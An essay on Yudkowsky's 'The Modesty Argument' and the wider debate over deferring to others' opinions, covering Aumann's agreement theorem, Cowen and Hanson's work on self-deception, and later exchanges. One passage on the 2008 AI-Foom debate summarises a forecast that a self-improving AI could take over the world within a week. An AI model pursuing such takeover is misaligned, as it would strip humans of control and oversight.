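# Yudkowsky's "The Modesty Argument" (2006) and the debate over deferring to others

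## The theorem behind the argument, and the first exchange in 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky published "The Modesty Argument" on the blog Overcoming Bias on 10 December 2006. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Robin Hanson, an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, had started the blog a few weeks earlier. Yudkowsky used the name for a claim that he attributed to Hanson and rejected: if two people know they disagree about a fact, even after exchanging reasons, each should move their probability toward the other's until they agree.

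The claim grew out of a theorem in Robert Aumann's four-page note *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann showed that two people who start from the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge between them. The theorem concerns Bayesians, people who assign a probability to every possible state of the world and revise it by the rules of probability as they learn things. A prior is the set of probabilities such a person would hold before receiving any information, so two people with a common prior would hold the same probabilities if given the same information. Common knowledge means more here than it does in everyday use. Each person knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's example is an event at which two people are both present and see each other there. Two people who tell each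 other their opinions, and trust each other, also reach common knowledge of them.

### Why the theorem holds

Cowen and Hanson explained the theorem through a story in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004; first version April 2001). John and Mary hear a noise, look out of neighbouring windows and see the same car speed away. John thinks it is an old Ford, and Mary thinks it is a newer Chevrolet. They exchange estimates of the car's age, with or without giving reasons, until the estimates stop changing and are common knowledge. Suppose John's final estimate is X years and Mary's is Y.

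Consider all the ways the world could be in which it is common knowledge that John estimates X and Mary estimates Y. John's reasons vary across these worlds. In some he had a clear view, and in others he knows a lot about cars, but his estimate is X in all of them. So if John knew only that he was in one of these worlds, he would still estimate X, since he would know that he had some good reason for it. If Mary knew only the same thing, she would still estimate Y. But they would then have the same information, and with a common prior they must give the same estimate, so X equals Y.

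Aumann's proof is the same argument in symbols. Let P be the set of worlds that common knowledge leaves open, divided into pieces P₁, P₂ and so on, one for each thing John might know. If John gives event A the probability q in every piece, then p(A ∩ Pⱼ) = q · p(Pⱼ), and adding these up gives p(A ∩ P) = q · p(P). Mary's pieces divide P differently but also add up to P, so her probability is also p(A ∩ P)/p(P).

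An example of Aumann's shows why the theorem needs the endless chain of knowing, and not just that each person knows the other's answer. Take four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and ask for the probability that the state is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Ben learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The true state is 1, so Ann's answer is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, but they still differ, because Ben cannot rule out state 3, in which Ann would not know whether his answer was 1/3 or 1. Suppose Ben now announces his answer of 1/3. In state 3, Ann could then rule out state 4 and would answer 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben rules out state 3 and changes his answer to 1/2.

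### Agreement without a midpoint

When two people reach agreement as the theorem describes, the probability they settle on need not be the average of their starting estimates. Hal Finney, a programmer who had followed the debate since 2001, gave an example in the comments on the 2006 post. Someone flips two fair coins out of sight, and both land heads. One person learns the result of the first coin, another learns the result of the second, and each reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. Each can then reason that the other would have reported 0 after seeing tails, so the other coin must be heads. Both therefore raise their estimates to 1, even though each heard the other say 1/2.

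Yudkowsky responded by narrowing the post's wording to disagreements that are common knowledge. Finney objected that Bayesians with a common prior never have common knowledge of a disagreement, and he changed the example so that the two people start out disagreeing. In the new version, everyone knows that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time. The person who saw the first coin reports 50%, the person who saw the second reports 60%, and after hearing each other both move to 100%. Compromising at 55% would have discarded nearly all the information in the two reports.

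The midpoint between two people's probabilities is sometimes the right answer. In Aumann's own illustration, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted. One sees a single toss land heads, and the other sees a different toss land tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these probabilities, both move to 1/2, because each can infer exactly what the other saw and the two observations count equally. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, the same 2/3 might rest on one toss or on four, and the first revision may not bring them to agreement, though further rounds will. In all these cases, the other person's opinion is evidence of what that person has seen, and how far it should move one's own opinion depends on the case.

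### How far the result stretches

Aumann's assumptions are demanding, and Cowen and Hanson spent much of their paper on how many of them can be loosened. John and Mary don't need to know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge merely that John's estimate of the car's age is at least as high as Mary's, their estimates must be equal. They also don't need to be certain that they heard each other correctly or that both are honest, because a small chance of error or dishonesty permits only a small gap between their estimates. They can even be full of biases, provided each has what Cowen and Hanson call a rational core, which is like the head of a company who treats reports from unreliable employees as data and corrects for their faults.

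Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's conditions. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, used two quantities to measure how far two people fall short of common knowledge. Roughly, δ is the degree to which they fail to recognise the situation they share, and ε is the chance, within that situation, that their opinions are not what they suppose. Their opinions can then differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), or about three percentage points when both quantities are 1%. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces full Bayesian rationality with a calibration condition, a weaker requirement on how forecasts match outcomes. Under that condition, a person and a predictive model reach approximate agreement quickly.

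Aaronson (2004) showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two Bayesians with a common prior can come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. He had expected to prove that agreement could take very long. His result weakens another possible objection to the argument, that two people might need to talk for years before they agreed. Fast agreement doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, constructed cases in which two agents agree at once on what to do and end up far worse off than they would have after a better conversation.

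The theory also predicts that successive opinions in an honest argument should follow a random walk. If John puts the car at six years and Mary answers three, Mary's best forecast of John's next estimate should be her own figure of three. If she could foresee that he would stay above it, he would be failing to use what she had just told him. In Aaronson's more extreme example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15% out of politeness. People's opinions don't move this way in ordinary life or, Cowen and Hanson add, in laboratory experiments.

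In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a talk to high-school students, Aaronson (2015) compared the way people usually concede gradually in an argument to haggling. He thought mathematicians at a blackboard come closer to the ideal, because five minutes later they may have switched positions and be arguing just as hard. This is a problem for the Modesty Argument, which prescribes that two people edge toward each other round by round. Both people can then predict which way they will move, which would never happen with Aumann's reasoners.

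### Priors, and the charge of dishonesty

The assumption of a common prior cannot be relaxed in the same way, because Bayesians with different priors can disagree forever even when they share every fact. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, did find a procedure by which agents with different priors still come to agree, but the number of messages grows with the number of possible states of the world, whereas Aaronson's bound does not depend on that number. The argument therefore depends on whether rational people may have different priors. Some theorists think that only a difference in information can justify a difference in belief, while others treat a prior like a taste, beyond criticism. Aumann had already noted that continued disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against the common prior, but added that such people may simply suspect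 each other of systematic bias.

Cowen and Hanson asked whether people who disagree live up to the standards they apply to others. They left open the harder question of which priors are rational. They began by asking what kind of prior could produce so much disagreement. Genes could carry the single belief *I reason better than other people*, but not a separate opinion on every topic people argue about, since there are more such topics than bits in human DNA. Combined with accidents of mood and of how a person first meets a topic, that one belief will generate endless disagreements. Cowen and Hanson call it a self-favouring prior, because the person holds it before any evidence. Under John's prior, John is the better reasoner if he is John, but Mary would be the better reasoner if he were Mary. Yet how well either of them judges a car depends on things like eyesight and experience, not on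 which of them "I" happens to be.

People object to this sort of belief in others. They complain about the judge who will not step aside from a case in which he has an interest, and about the manager who trusts his own judgment over that of better-qualified subordinates. But they seldom notice it in themselves. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. The two economists call this double standard dishonest, but they do not accuse anyone of lying. They think most people believe what they say and deceive themselves about why they believe it.

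The charge depends on inferring a general standard from scattered complaints. People may complain about a judge's bias because the stakes are high or the bias is obvious, without believing that nobody may ever start out trusting himself more than others. Cowen and Hanson allowed that a reader can escape the conclusion if he is willing to defend self-favouring priors and to stop criticising other people for them.

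### Where priors come from

Hanson tried to close the loophole from another side, by asking how people came by their priors. In the usual models everyone knows everyone's prior for certain, so nobody can put a probability on having received a different one. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, added an earlier, imaginary stage at which a person does not yet know who will get which prior. The person's beliefs at that stage are a "pre-prior". One condition links the two stages: a person's prior must be what the pre-prior becomes on learning which priors nature handed out. With qᵢ for the pre-prior of person i, and p₁ to p_N for the priors of everyone involved, the condition for any event E is

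qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

Only i's own prior appears on the right side of the equation. So once i's prior is fixed, i must believe that nobody else's prior carries any information about E. In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe really was more likely, and that his colleague's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it follows his own. If one of them instead accepts that swapping their priors would not have changed the chance of a finite universe, then by the equation that chance equals his own original probability before the swap and his colleague's original probability after it. The two probabilities must therefore be equal, which means the astronomers don't disagree.

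Ordinary accounts of where beliefs come from do not give the astronomers the reason they need to favour their own priors. If there were a gene for optimism, a brother and sister would each inherit it by chance, and neither would be more likely to get it in a world where optimism was justified. Hanson (2018), in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, stated the belief required for disagreement as "my prior had special origins", and compared an arbitrary prior to one that somebody had just altered with a brain probe, a change most people would want to undo.

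The conclusion follows if one accepts the linking condition, which Hanson defended as plausible but did not derive from more basic principles. The condition requires a person's priors to be consistent with beliefs he never held, from a time before he had any beliefs. It also allows people to disagree if they differ about the origins of their priors, as the paper's title indicates.

### Counting the honest

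Self-favouring priors may explain most disagreement. Cowen and Hanson call a person meta-rational who has no such prior, seeks the truth honestly, and forms opinions as if understanding the theory of disagreement. Two meta-rational people should recognise each other in a long enough conversation, because their opinions would change unpredictably while other people would hold to theirs. They should then have no dishonest disagreements left.

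If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each of the N people has C long conversations with randomly chosen partners, there are CN/2 conversations. Both partners are meta-rational in a share f² of these, so the world should contain about f²CN/2 agreeing pairs. With two billion people, one in 10,000 of them meta-rational, and 100 long conversations each, the formula gives 1,000 pairs. With two million academics, the same fraction, and 1,000 conversations each, it gives ten. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pair, apart from cults and devoted followers, and concluded that meta-rational people are either extremely rare or have no way of recognizing each other.

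The worldwide figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since two economists could easily miss a thousand quiet pairs among two billion people. The calculation is stronger evidence against higher estimates of f. The number of pairs is proportional to the square of f, so raising f to one in a hundred gives ten million pairs, and somebody would have noticed those.

Cowen and Hanson advise a reader who hopes to be one of the few to give less weight to his intelligence and information than to the chance that he is deceiving himself at that moment. He can't agree with everybody, because other people disagree among themselves, and there are many ways to define a middle position. They suggest looking for outward signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, emotional arousal, an inability to state one's supporting arguments and an unwillingness to consider contrary ones. The reader would then disagree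 only with people who show the signs more strongly than he does. But they recognized that a self-deceiver will pick whichever signs favour him, and wrote, "We have no general recipe for how to proceed."

### The exchange on the Extropians list

Yudkowsky encountered these ideas five years before the blog post, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. On 27 April, Hanson (2001), in *How You Do Not Tell the Truth*, announced the paper's first draft there, with a more provocative title accusing academics of self-deception. Yudkowsky (2001), in *How You Say You Tell the Truth*, replied on 2 May that everything Hanson had observed would also be true in a world where rational people were so thinly spread that they seldom met. When two of them did meet, each would mistake the other for one of the majority.

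Such a person could not prove it by saying so. Yudkowsky imagined a listener who hears someone say "I am a genius". If one person in a million is a genius and one in ten overrates himself, and both kinds of speaker use the same words, the odds are 100,000 to 1 that the speaker is overrating himself. The odds get worse if real geniuses foresee this and keep quiet. Giving a special reason to be believed does not help, because every self-deceiver has one too, and they all sound alike to the listener. Even an artificial intelligence that truthfully said it lacked the human causes of self-deception would sound like one more speaker with an excuse. Yudkowsky then said he was substantially less self-deceptive than Hanson, but granted that nothing he wrote could convince anyone of it, so observers would have to judge by a person's work.

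Hanson's reply (2001), *Re: How You Say You Tell the Truth*, came the same day. He agreed that the observations allowed for a few rational people, and thought the situation less hopeless than Yudkowsky had. He suggested that the two of them could first study third parties to find signs that separate the more self-deceived from the less, and only then apply those signs to themselves. A sufficiently cunning self-deceiver might still bias the choice of signs in advance, which Hanson took as a reason to defer to other people's research on the subject. The proposal answers Yudkowsky's puzzle by replacing testimony with a test that the speaker did not design. It depends on finding reliable signs, and in 2004 Cowen and Hanson were still describing theirs as candidates for further research.

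At this stage the two agreed more than they would in 2006. In a message of 3 May Yudkowsky told Finney that the paper contained a rigorous proof that if a disagreement survives discussion, at least one party must believe he is more likely to be rational than the other. His only reservation was about whether this means everyone who disagrees is at fault. Later that day he wrote that two geniuses who did not know each other's level would each be right to assume he was probably the more rational, though in most cases people must be overrating themselves. When Finney said that he found the discussion of common priors hard to follow, Hanson answered on 4 May that this was "the weakest part of our argument", and that he and Cowen took no side on which assumption was at fault.

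By 8 May Hanson and Yudkowsky had reached the point that would divide them. Hanson wrote that to prefer your own mind's output to someone else's, you have to assume that you are the more meta-rational. Yudkowsky had objected that it is enough to think yourself better informed or a better thinker. This need not produce a disagreement, he said, since both people may accept that one of them knows more and shift the compromise toward that person's view.

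## The 2006 post: its thought experiments and the replies

Five years after the exchange on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky presented his side of the dispute on Overcoming Bias, beginning with the difference between agreement and accuracy. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with each other, but someone sitting at home with the curtains drawn can also draw five matching maps that need not resemble the city. Aumann's Bayesians reach agreement without aiming for it, because each is trying to be accurate. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that people who set out to agree would become accurate by doing so.

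Hanson replied in the comments some days later that one can criticise a belief without having an exact rule for the right one. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of .3 and its denial .9. These should sum to 1, so a critic might suggest scaling them down to .25 and .75. Those may not be the best numbers, but the original ones are still wrong. Hanson said he would similarly suggest a middle belief to two people who disagree, to show that they had a reasonable alternative.

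The analogy is imperfect because the .3 and the .9 belong to one person, who has certainly made a mistake. When two people disagree after a full discussion, at least one has made a mistake, but the other may have nothing to correct.

### Averaging with a creationist

Yudkowsky granted that the two people gain as a pair if they compromise. One measure of accuracy is the log score, the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what turned out true. Zero is perfect and lower is worse. Suppose you give natural selection a probability of 0.99, a creationist gives it 0.01, and natural selection is true. You score −0.01 and the creationist scores −4.61, for an average of −2.31. If you both move to 0.5, the average of your probabilities, you each score −0.69. The average score would improve by the same amount if natural selection were false. Jensen's inequality guarantees that compromising this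 way never lowers the average score, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. But when natural selection is true, your score falls and the creationist receives all of the gain.

Yudkowsky imagined a contract under which he and a creationist would both use drugs or hypnosis to move their belief in creationism to 50%. If he cared about the creationist's accuracy as much as his own, he would sign it as an act of altruism. Signing would not mean he thought creationism 50% likely, since then he wouldn't need a contract.

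The best answer to this uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they would have. If you can't tell whether you are the honest truth-seeker or the stubborn self-deceiver, your expected score is the average of the two scores, so whatever raises the average also raises your expected score.

Let t be the chance that you are on the right side. If you state a probability of x, your expected score is

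t · ln x + (1 − t) · ln(1 − x),

which is highest when x = t. The midpoint of 0.5 is therefore your own best estimate only if you are as likely to be the mistaken party as the creationist is.

| Chance that you are the mistaken one | Expected score if you stay at 0.99 | Expected score if you move to 0.5 | Best probability to state, and its expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.31 | −0.69 | 0.50 (−0.69) |
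| 10% | −0.47 | −0.69 | 0.90 (−0.33) |
| 1% | −0.06 | −0.69 | 0.99 (−0.06) |

If the chance is 10%, refusing to move is better than splitting the difference, though a small move to 0.9 is better than either. So the gain to the pair gives you a reason to compromise only if you also accept the veil, and Yudkowsky did not. He thought he knew which of the two was the fool: "It's the other guy." He admitted this sounds unconvincing in the abstract, and that the creationist could say the same to a television audience. But he thought someone facing an actual creationist has valid evidence about which of them is wrong.

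Hanson said he usually had to go with the rough middle of expert opinion, which is against creationism, so he did not propose to meet the creationist halfway either. He called the choice of experts a thorny issue. Carl Shulman, another commenter, asked whether the right experts were college graduates, people with science doctorates, members of elite scientific societies or Nobel laureates. He favoured narrowing the group to its most capable members until it became so small that random error outweighed the gain in quality. This approach is still a form of deference, but it treats the creationist's opinion as one among a great many, whereas under the Modesty Argument two people who disagree each move toward the other's view.

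### Dreamers, patients and a telephone bill

In the next examples, two parties say the same thing, but only one has good grounds for it. People who are dreaming may be convinced that they are awake. Yudkowsky argued that a person who is awake still knows it, and would become less accurate if a clever argument persuaded him to doubt it. One commenter objected that this measures the person's accuracy only while he is awake. The commenter argued that the habit of trusting the feeling of being awake also causes errors during dreams, which should count for something.

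A thought experiment about a superintelligent AI first turned Yudkowsky against modesty. He had once found it reasonable that, if people who feel 99% certain are right only 70% of the time, they should treat that feeling as 70% certainty. Then he asked whether the first superintelligence should make the same correction. When it came into being, nearly everyone who had ever believed himself superintelligent would have been a psychiatric patient who thought he was God. The AI would have a detailed and accurate model of its own mind, but a patient can claim to have one too, and may sincerely believe it. Yudkowsky did not think this meant the AI should wonder whether it was a patient. He used the example again in 2017.

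The AI example is a grander version of Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a genius who, going by the odds, would be judged an overconfident fool. Hanson replied in 2001 that the case gave a glimpse of how different life might be among mostly meta-rational posthumans. Shulman gave a fuller answer in 2006, arguing that the AI can describe the model convincingly and perform feats of superintelligence, while a patient can do neither. Hanson put such patients in the same class as parrots and chatbots, because so many observers can see that something is wrong with them that self-interest probably plays little part in the judgment. Both replies distinguish the AI from the patients by evidence that other people can check. Yudkowsky went further and suggested that an evolutionist and a creationist might also belong in different classes, though he conceded that this sounded "astoundingly arrogant".

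The last example was real, and it had prompted the post. Verizon, an American telephone company, quoted a customer named George .002 cents per kilobyte for data used in Canada, then charged him .002 dollars per kilobyte. The bill came to $71, a hundred times what he expected, according to Techdirt's *Verizon Draws More Attention To Telco's Dubious Math Skills* (2007). George called to complain and spoke to five successively higher levels of staff, none of whom could see a difference between the two prices. The floor manager told him that everyone he had spoken to had already explained that the bill was correct.

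Yudkowsky asked whether George should have started to doubt his arithmetic. George and the staff would have improved their average log score by pooling their estimates, as in the creationist example. If that is a bad reason for George to change his estimate, Yudkowsky asked, why is it a good reason in other cases? He admitted he was arguing from personal incredulity. George was right, however. As Popken (2006) reported in *Verizon Customer Gets Full Refund*, on the day the post appeared, Verizon returned all the money and told him to keep in mind that the rate was .002 dollars.

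Hanson thought the example was unrepresentative. He guessed that the company is usually right when customers dispute a bill, and that the case that attracts attention is an exception. He granted that one side can sometimes be obviously right, but asked how people could tell when they were in such a case. The mere impression of being in one is "a very unreliable indicator", because people have it far too often. Hanson concluded that we should dismiss the other side less often than we are inclined to, until we find a reason to think we are less prone to this error than others.

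Shulman agreed that someone who knows only that he is in a dispute with Verizon should expect to be wrong. But George might also know, from test scores or contest results, that he was unusually good at mathematics. The staff were all reading from the same computer display, so their five opinions were little more evidence than one. Admitting the error could also have meant cutting many other bills by 99%. Another commenter noted that George could have been modest and still reached the right answer by considering what people outside Verizon think about dollars and cents.

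This is the best reply to Hanson's question, since none of these signs depends on how sure George feels. They are also better evidence in George's case than in an ordinary argument about politics or philosophy, where there is no agreed arithmetic and each side can find a sign in its own favour. Shulman thought it was largely an empirical question how far to trust such details, given the risk of self-serving bias.

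### Finney's case for symmetry

Yudkowsky chose examples in which the two sides plainly differ. Finney had described the opposite case on the Extropians' list in March 2005, in reply to another member, Russell Wallace. Wallace had said that people's beliefs depend on their genes and general experience as well as on what they have learned about the question. To remove those differences, Finney imagined a machine that makes an exact duplicate of you. The two of you study some question separately for a year, after which you give a probability of 1/10 and your duplicate gives 9/10. You might as easily have been the other one, and with his information you would presumably have reached his answer. Finney asked whether you could still favour your own number simply because it was yours.

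It is hard to see how you could. You have none of the evidence about ability that helped George, because you and your duplicate had the same mind a year ago. But as with Finney's two coins, the answer need not be the midpoint. Suppose you both began at 1/10 and then found independent evidence. Yours cancels out, while your duplicate's multiplies the odds by 81. You should then both end at 9/10.

Wallace resisted the idea that one might as easily have been somebody else. Yudkowsky's post quotes his remark that although a rock doesn't know whether it is Wallace or a rock, this doesn't mean Wallace could have been a rock. The remark has little force against a thought experiment about an exact duplicate, but more against one that places strangers behind a veil of ignorance, because strangers differ in ways that may bear on which of them is right.

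Finney (2006) posted *Agreeing to Agree* on the same day as Yudkowsky's essay. He called Aumann's theorem probably the most challenging result in the study of human bias. He also pointed to related theorems showing that rational people will not bet against each other, since another person's willingness to take your bet is evidence that you are wrong. He was struck that people faced with such results cheerfully admit that humans are overconfident, but resist the conclusion that their own opinions are probably no better than average and look for loopholes. Finney acknowledged that loopholes exist, above all the assumption of common priors.

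His practice was milder than the rule Yudkowsky attacked. The theorem had made him less committed to his positions and more willing to suppose that others had good reasons for theirs. Sometimes he was still unpersuaded, but he recognised that he then had to regard the other person as irrational and biased.

### Modesty in practice

Yudkowsky also suspected that people who professed modesty did not practise it. If a scientist who has spent years on an unpopular hypothesis accepts the Modesty Argument, his estimate of his chance of success should fall by orders of magnitude, and his plans should change. Yudkowsky had seen at least two people respond that science as a whole does better when scientists pursue their own hypotheses, and then carry on exactly as before. They had known about this benefit when they made their plans, so it could hardly cancel out the new evidence exactly. He compared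 this to keeping the same investments after the expected returns on some of them had changed by a factor of a hundred.

He immediately conceded that this refutes nothing, since an argument doesn't become weaker when its supporters fail to follow it. Cowen and Hanson had noticed the same behaviour and explained it differently. They wrote that academics went on disagreeing even after accepting that disagreement is irrational, and that this suggests most people are fundamentally content not to be truth-seekers.

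Yudkowsky ended the post without giving a rule. He thought modesty was only sometimes a good idea, and he preferred to use his own judgment case by case, even though he knew it might be biased in his favour. He suspected that the puzzle involved anthropics, the theory of how to reason about which observer one is. That subject still confused him, and he said he could not fully explain where the argument goes wrong.

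### Did anyone hold the view?

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had attacked a straw man. Finney doubted that anyone would defend the argument as stated, at least on the basis of Aumann's theorem. Another commenter said that its supposed advocates would apply it only between people who are honestly trying to reason well, and cited Cowen and Hanson's advice about looking for signs of self-deception. When someone suggested limiting modesty to people at least as rational as oneself, Yudkowsky answered that two people may also disagree about who meets that standard, which gives them a second disagreement to settle. He asked Hanson and Finney to state their own procedure, and said he was willing to hear that he had invented a straw man.

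Hanson's writings partly support the objection. He and Cowen had said that nobody can agree with everyone. In the comments, he offered the midpoint as an illustration and asked people to dismiss their opponents less often, which is much weaker than asking them never to do it.

But Hanson had taken the step Yudkowsky describes, in which the other person's continued disagreement counts as evidence even after there are no more reasons to give. He wrote in 2001 that his argument was about responding to opinions, not arguments. About a year after the 2008 debate described below, he wrote in a comment that one can resolve a disagreement by moving toward the other person's opinion, and that he felt able to call failing to do so irrational if it reduces one's average accuracy. A reader asked him how far to move and what the average was taken over. The creationist example also raises the question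 about the average, because a policy can improve average accuracy over many disputes and still be a mistake in a dispute where you have good evidence about who is wrong.

So Hanson held that people should by default, though not always, move toward the other person's view, and that anyone who doesn't needs a reason besides his own conviction. Yudkowsky's examples refute the rule that people must always converge, but not Hanson's default, because in the strongest examples there is such a reason.

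### The failure to agree in 2008

Two years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky themselves had a long disagreement about how fast AI would advance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI could begin to improve itself and become powerful enough to take over the world, perhaps within a week, though he said his argument would also hold if it took two years. Hanson also thought that economic growth might become a hundred or a thousand times faster within the next century, but he expected many projects to share in it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* later argued that high confidence in a fast takeoff would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments.

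Both men knew the theorem but did not reach agreement. This fits Cowen and Hanson's view that meta-rational people are extremely rare. It also fits Yudkowsky's view that people cannot get the Bayesians' results by imitating their agreement, so it does little to decide between the two views.

Yudkowsky explained the disagreement on 8 December by saying that Hanson treated AIs as sealed boxes, much like human workers but cheaper, while he had spent his career trying to look inside the box. He thought that two people can settle a lasting disagreement only if each uncovers the real source of his own belief, and that neither can do this for the other. Hanson noted that Yudkowsky's forecast went far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate, and asked what Yudkowsky knew that they did not and why he couldn't tell them. He added that the scenario flattered "Einstein wannabes"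 by making a few deep thinkers enormously important. Yudkowsky thought the economists' experience settled little because all of it concerned human beings.

Hanson and Yudkowsky tried to find a referee. Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, an economist who studied intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether the two had already discussed the question, and learned that Jones had read Hanson's paper on the subject and liked it. Yudkowsky agreed to see Jones's reply anyway. He mentioned that, for a similar reason, he had avoided citing a researcher who shared one of his views: he had already influenced that person's opinions.

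On 10 December 2008, two years after the Modesty post, Yudkowsky described how such a disagreement can last. Suppose you tell another reasoner that a fair coin has probably landed heads, with odds of 4 to 1, and he replies that he now puts heads at 25%, or 1 to 3. If he took your evidence at full strength, his own evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, and you should accept his figure. But he may think you overrate yourself and count your evidence as only 2 to 1, in which case his own evidence favours tails by 6 to 1. If you stand by your 4 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 6, and you should put heads at 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, which does not follow from its own odds.) The two of you now differ only about how far you can be trusted, and at that level, he wrote, the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

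Yudkowsky listed three reasons a person might give for refusing to defer: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, the other person is clearly not taking one's own arguments into account, or the other person clearly trusts himself too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists, and suggested that people rely on such a fault only when it is obvious even to outsiders.

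Hanson answered that two people cannot both follow this rule if each knows that the other does. If he knew that Yudkowsky would hold out only when one of the three conditions clearly applied, he would take Yudkowsky's holding out as proof that one did, and would give way. Finney rejected the second reason, arguing that a rational person who has no time to study your arguments but still does not budge is giving you evidence that he has good reasons. Finney saw no respectful way to agree to disagree.

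After the debate, Hanson offered the more general explanation that people see their own reasons in detail and other people's only in outline, so their own seem weightier. When a reader suggested that this might justify keeping one's own view, Hanson replied that the other person also sees his own reasons in detail, and asked how that could justify both people in keeping different views.

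## Inadequate Equilibria (2017): case histories and a general case against modesty

Yudkowsky ended the 2006 post without a rule for when to trust one's own judgment. His book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in November 2017, came closer to giving one. In it he also widened his target to what he called modest epistemology, the view that one should be very reluctant to trust one's own reasoning over that of the majority or of recognised experts. Hal Finney, for one, had openly advocated this view. He wrote that on most issues he considered the average opinion of humanity a better guide to the truth than his own judgment, and that people should need strong reasons to depart from it.

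### When an outsider may know better

The book's main addition is an account of when institutions fail. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky (2017) started with the short-term prices of heavily traded shares, which he thinks nobody should expect to estimate better than the market does. Thousands of well-paid people look for errors in these prices. Anyone who finds one can make money by trading on it, and the trade moves the price toward the right value. Five of the twenty people Yudkowsky asked had found a $20 bill on the street, but a bill that had lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York would probably be a fake, because someone would already have taken a real one. He thinks an apparent bargain among large American shares deserves the same suspicion.

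Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate if it leaves large and fairly cheap improvements undone, even ones that people know about. He sorts the causes into three groups. The people who make a decision may not be the ones who benefit from it. Some people may have information that others lack. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, although everyone would gain if all changed together.

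An outsider can't always profit from an inadequate system. Only the Bank of Japan controls Japan's money supply, and its governors receive no bonus if the economy grows. If they choose a bad policy, share prices will already reflect it, so someone who spots the mistake can neither correct it nor profit from it. Such a mistake can therefore last for years.

This reasoning removes one reason for deferring to an institution, but it doesn't show that the institution is wrong. Yudkowsky said he would not have been very surprised to find the Bank either competent or incompetent. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, he warned that careless cynicism is usually mistaken. For example, babies died in American hospitals for want of a safer intravenous food called Omegaven. When nobody could legally sell it across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to buy it in Boston,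 so it would be a mistake to explain the deaths by supposing that parents didn't care.

He had himself trusted doctors both too little and too much. He once feared that hospital staff were ignoring his girlfriend's stroke, but she was having her first migraine. He also put up with dandruff for eight years after a dermatologist's treatment failed, then read online that a fungus often causes it and cured it with a stronger shampoo. He decided to trust neither his doctor nor himself without checking.

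For the most part, Yudkowsky claimed only that he could pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts. He compared this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it.

### The Bank of Japan

In a draft report on AI and economic growth, Yudkowsky declined to use Japan as an example of a developed economy's normal growth, because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend, whom he calls John, asked how he could know this. Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and heavy regulation. John had also seen Yudkowsky's contrarian opinions go badly wrong before, for instance about the causes of obesity.

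Yudkowsky took the criticism from Scott Sumner, an economist and blogger, rather than working it out himself. He chose to rely on Sumner after watching whose short-term predictions came true and following the arguments as well as he could. He later found that Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank, and that Japanese governments had pressed it to create more money. The case is therefore weak evidence against deference, because someone who deferred to leading monetary economists in general, rather than only to the Bank's board, might have reached the same opinion.

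In the spring of 2013, less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank changed course under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been falling before the change and immediately afterward grew by 2.3%. He concluded that a lack of money had been holding the economy far below its capacity.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared this account with the official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2% that year, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend. Inflation also stayed below the Bank's 2% target until 2022, except for a brief jump in 2014 that he attributed to a tax rise. Barnett did not think the Bank was wrong to create more money, but he thought Yudkowsky was wrong about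 the effects.

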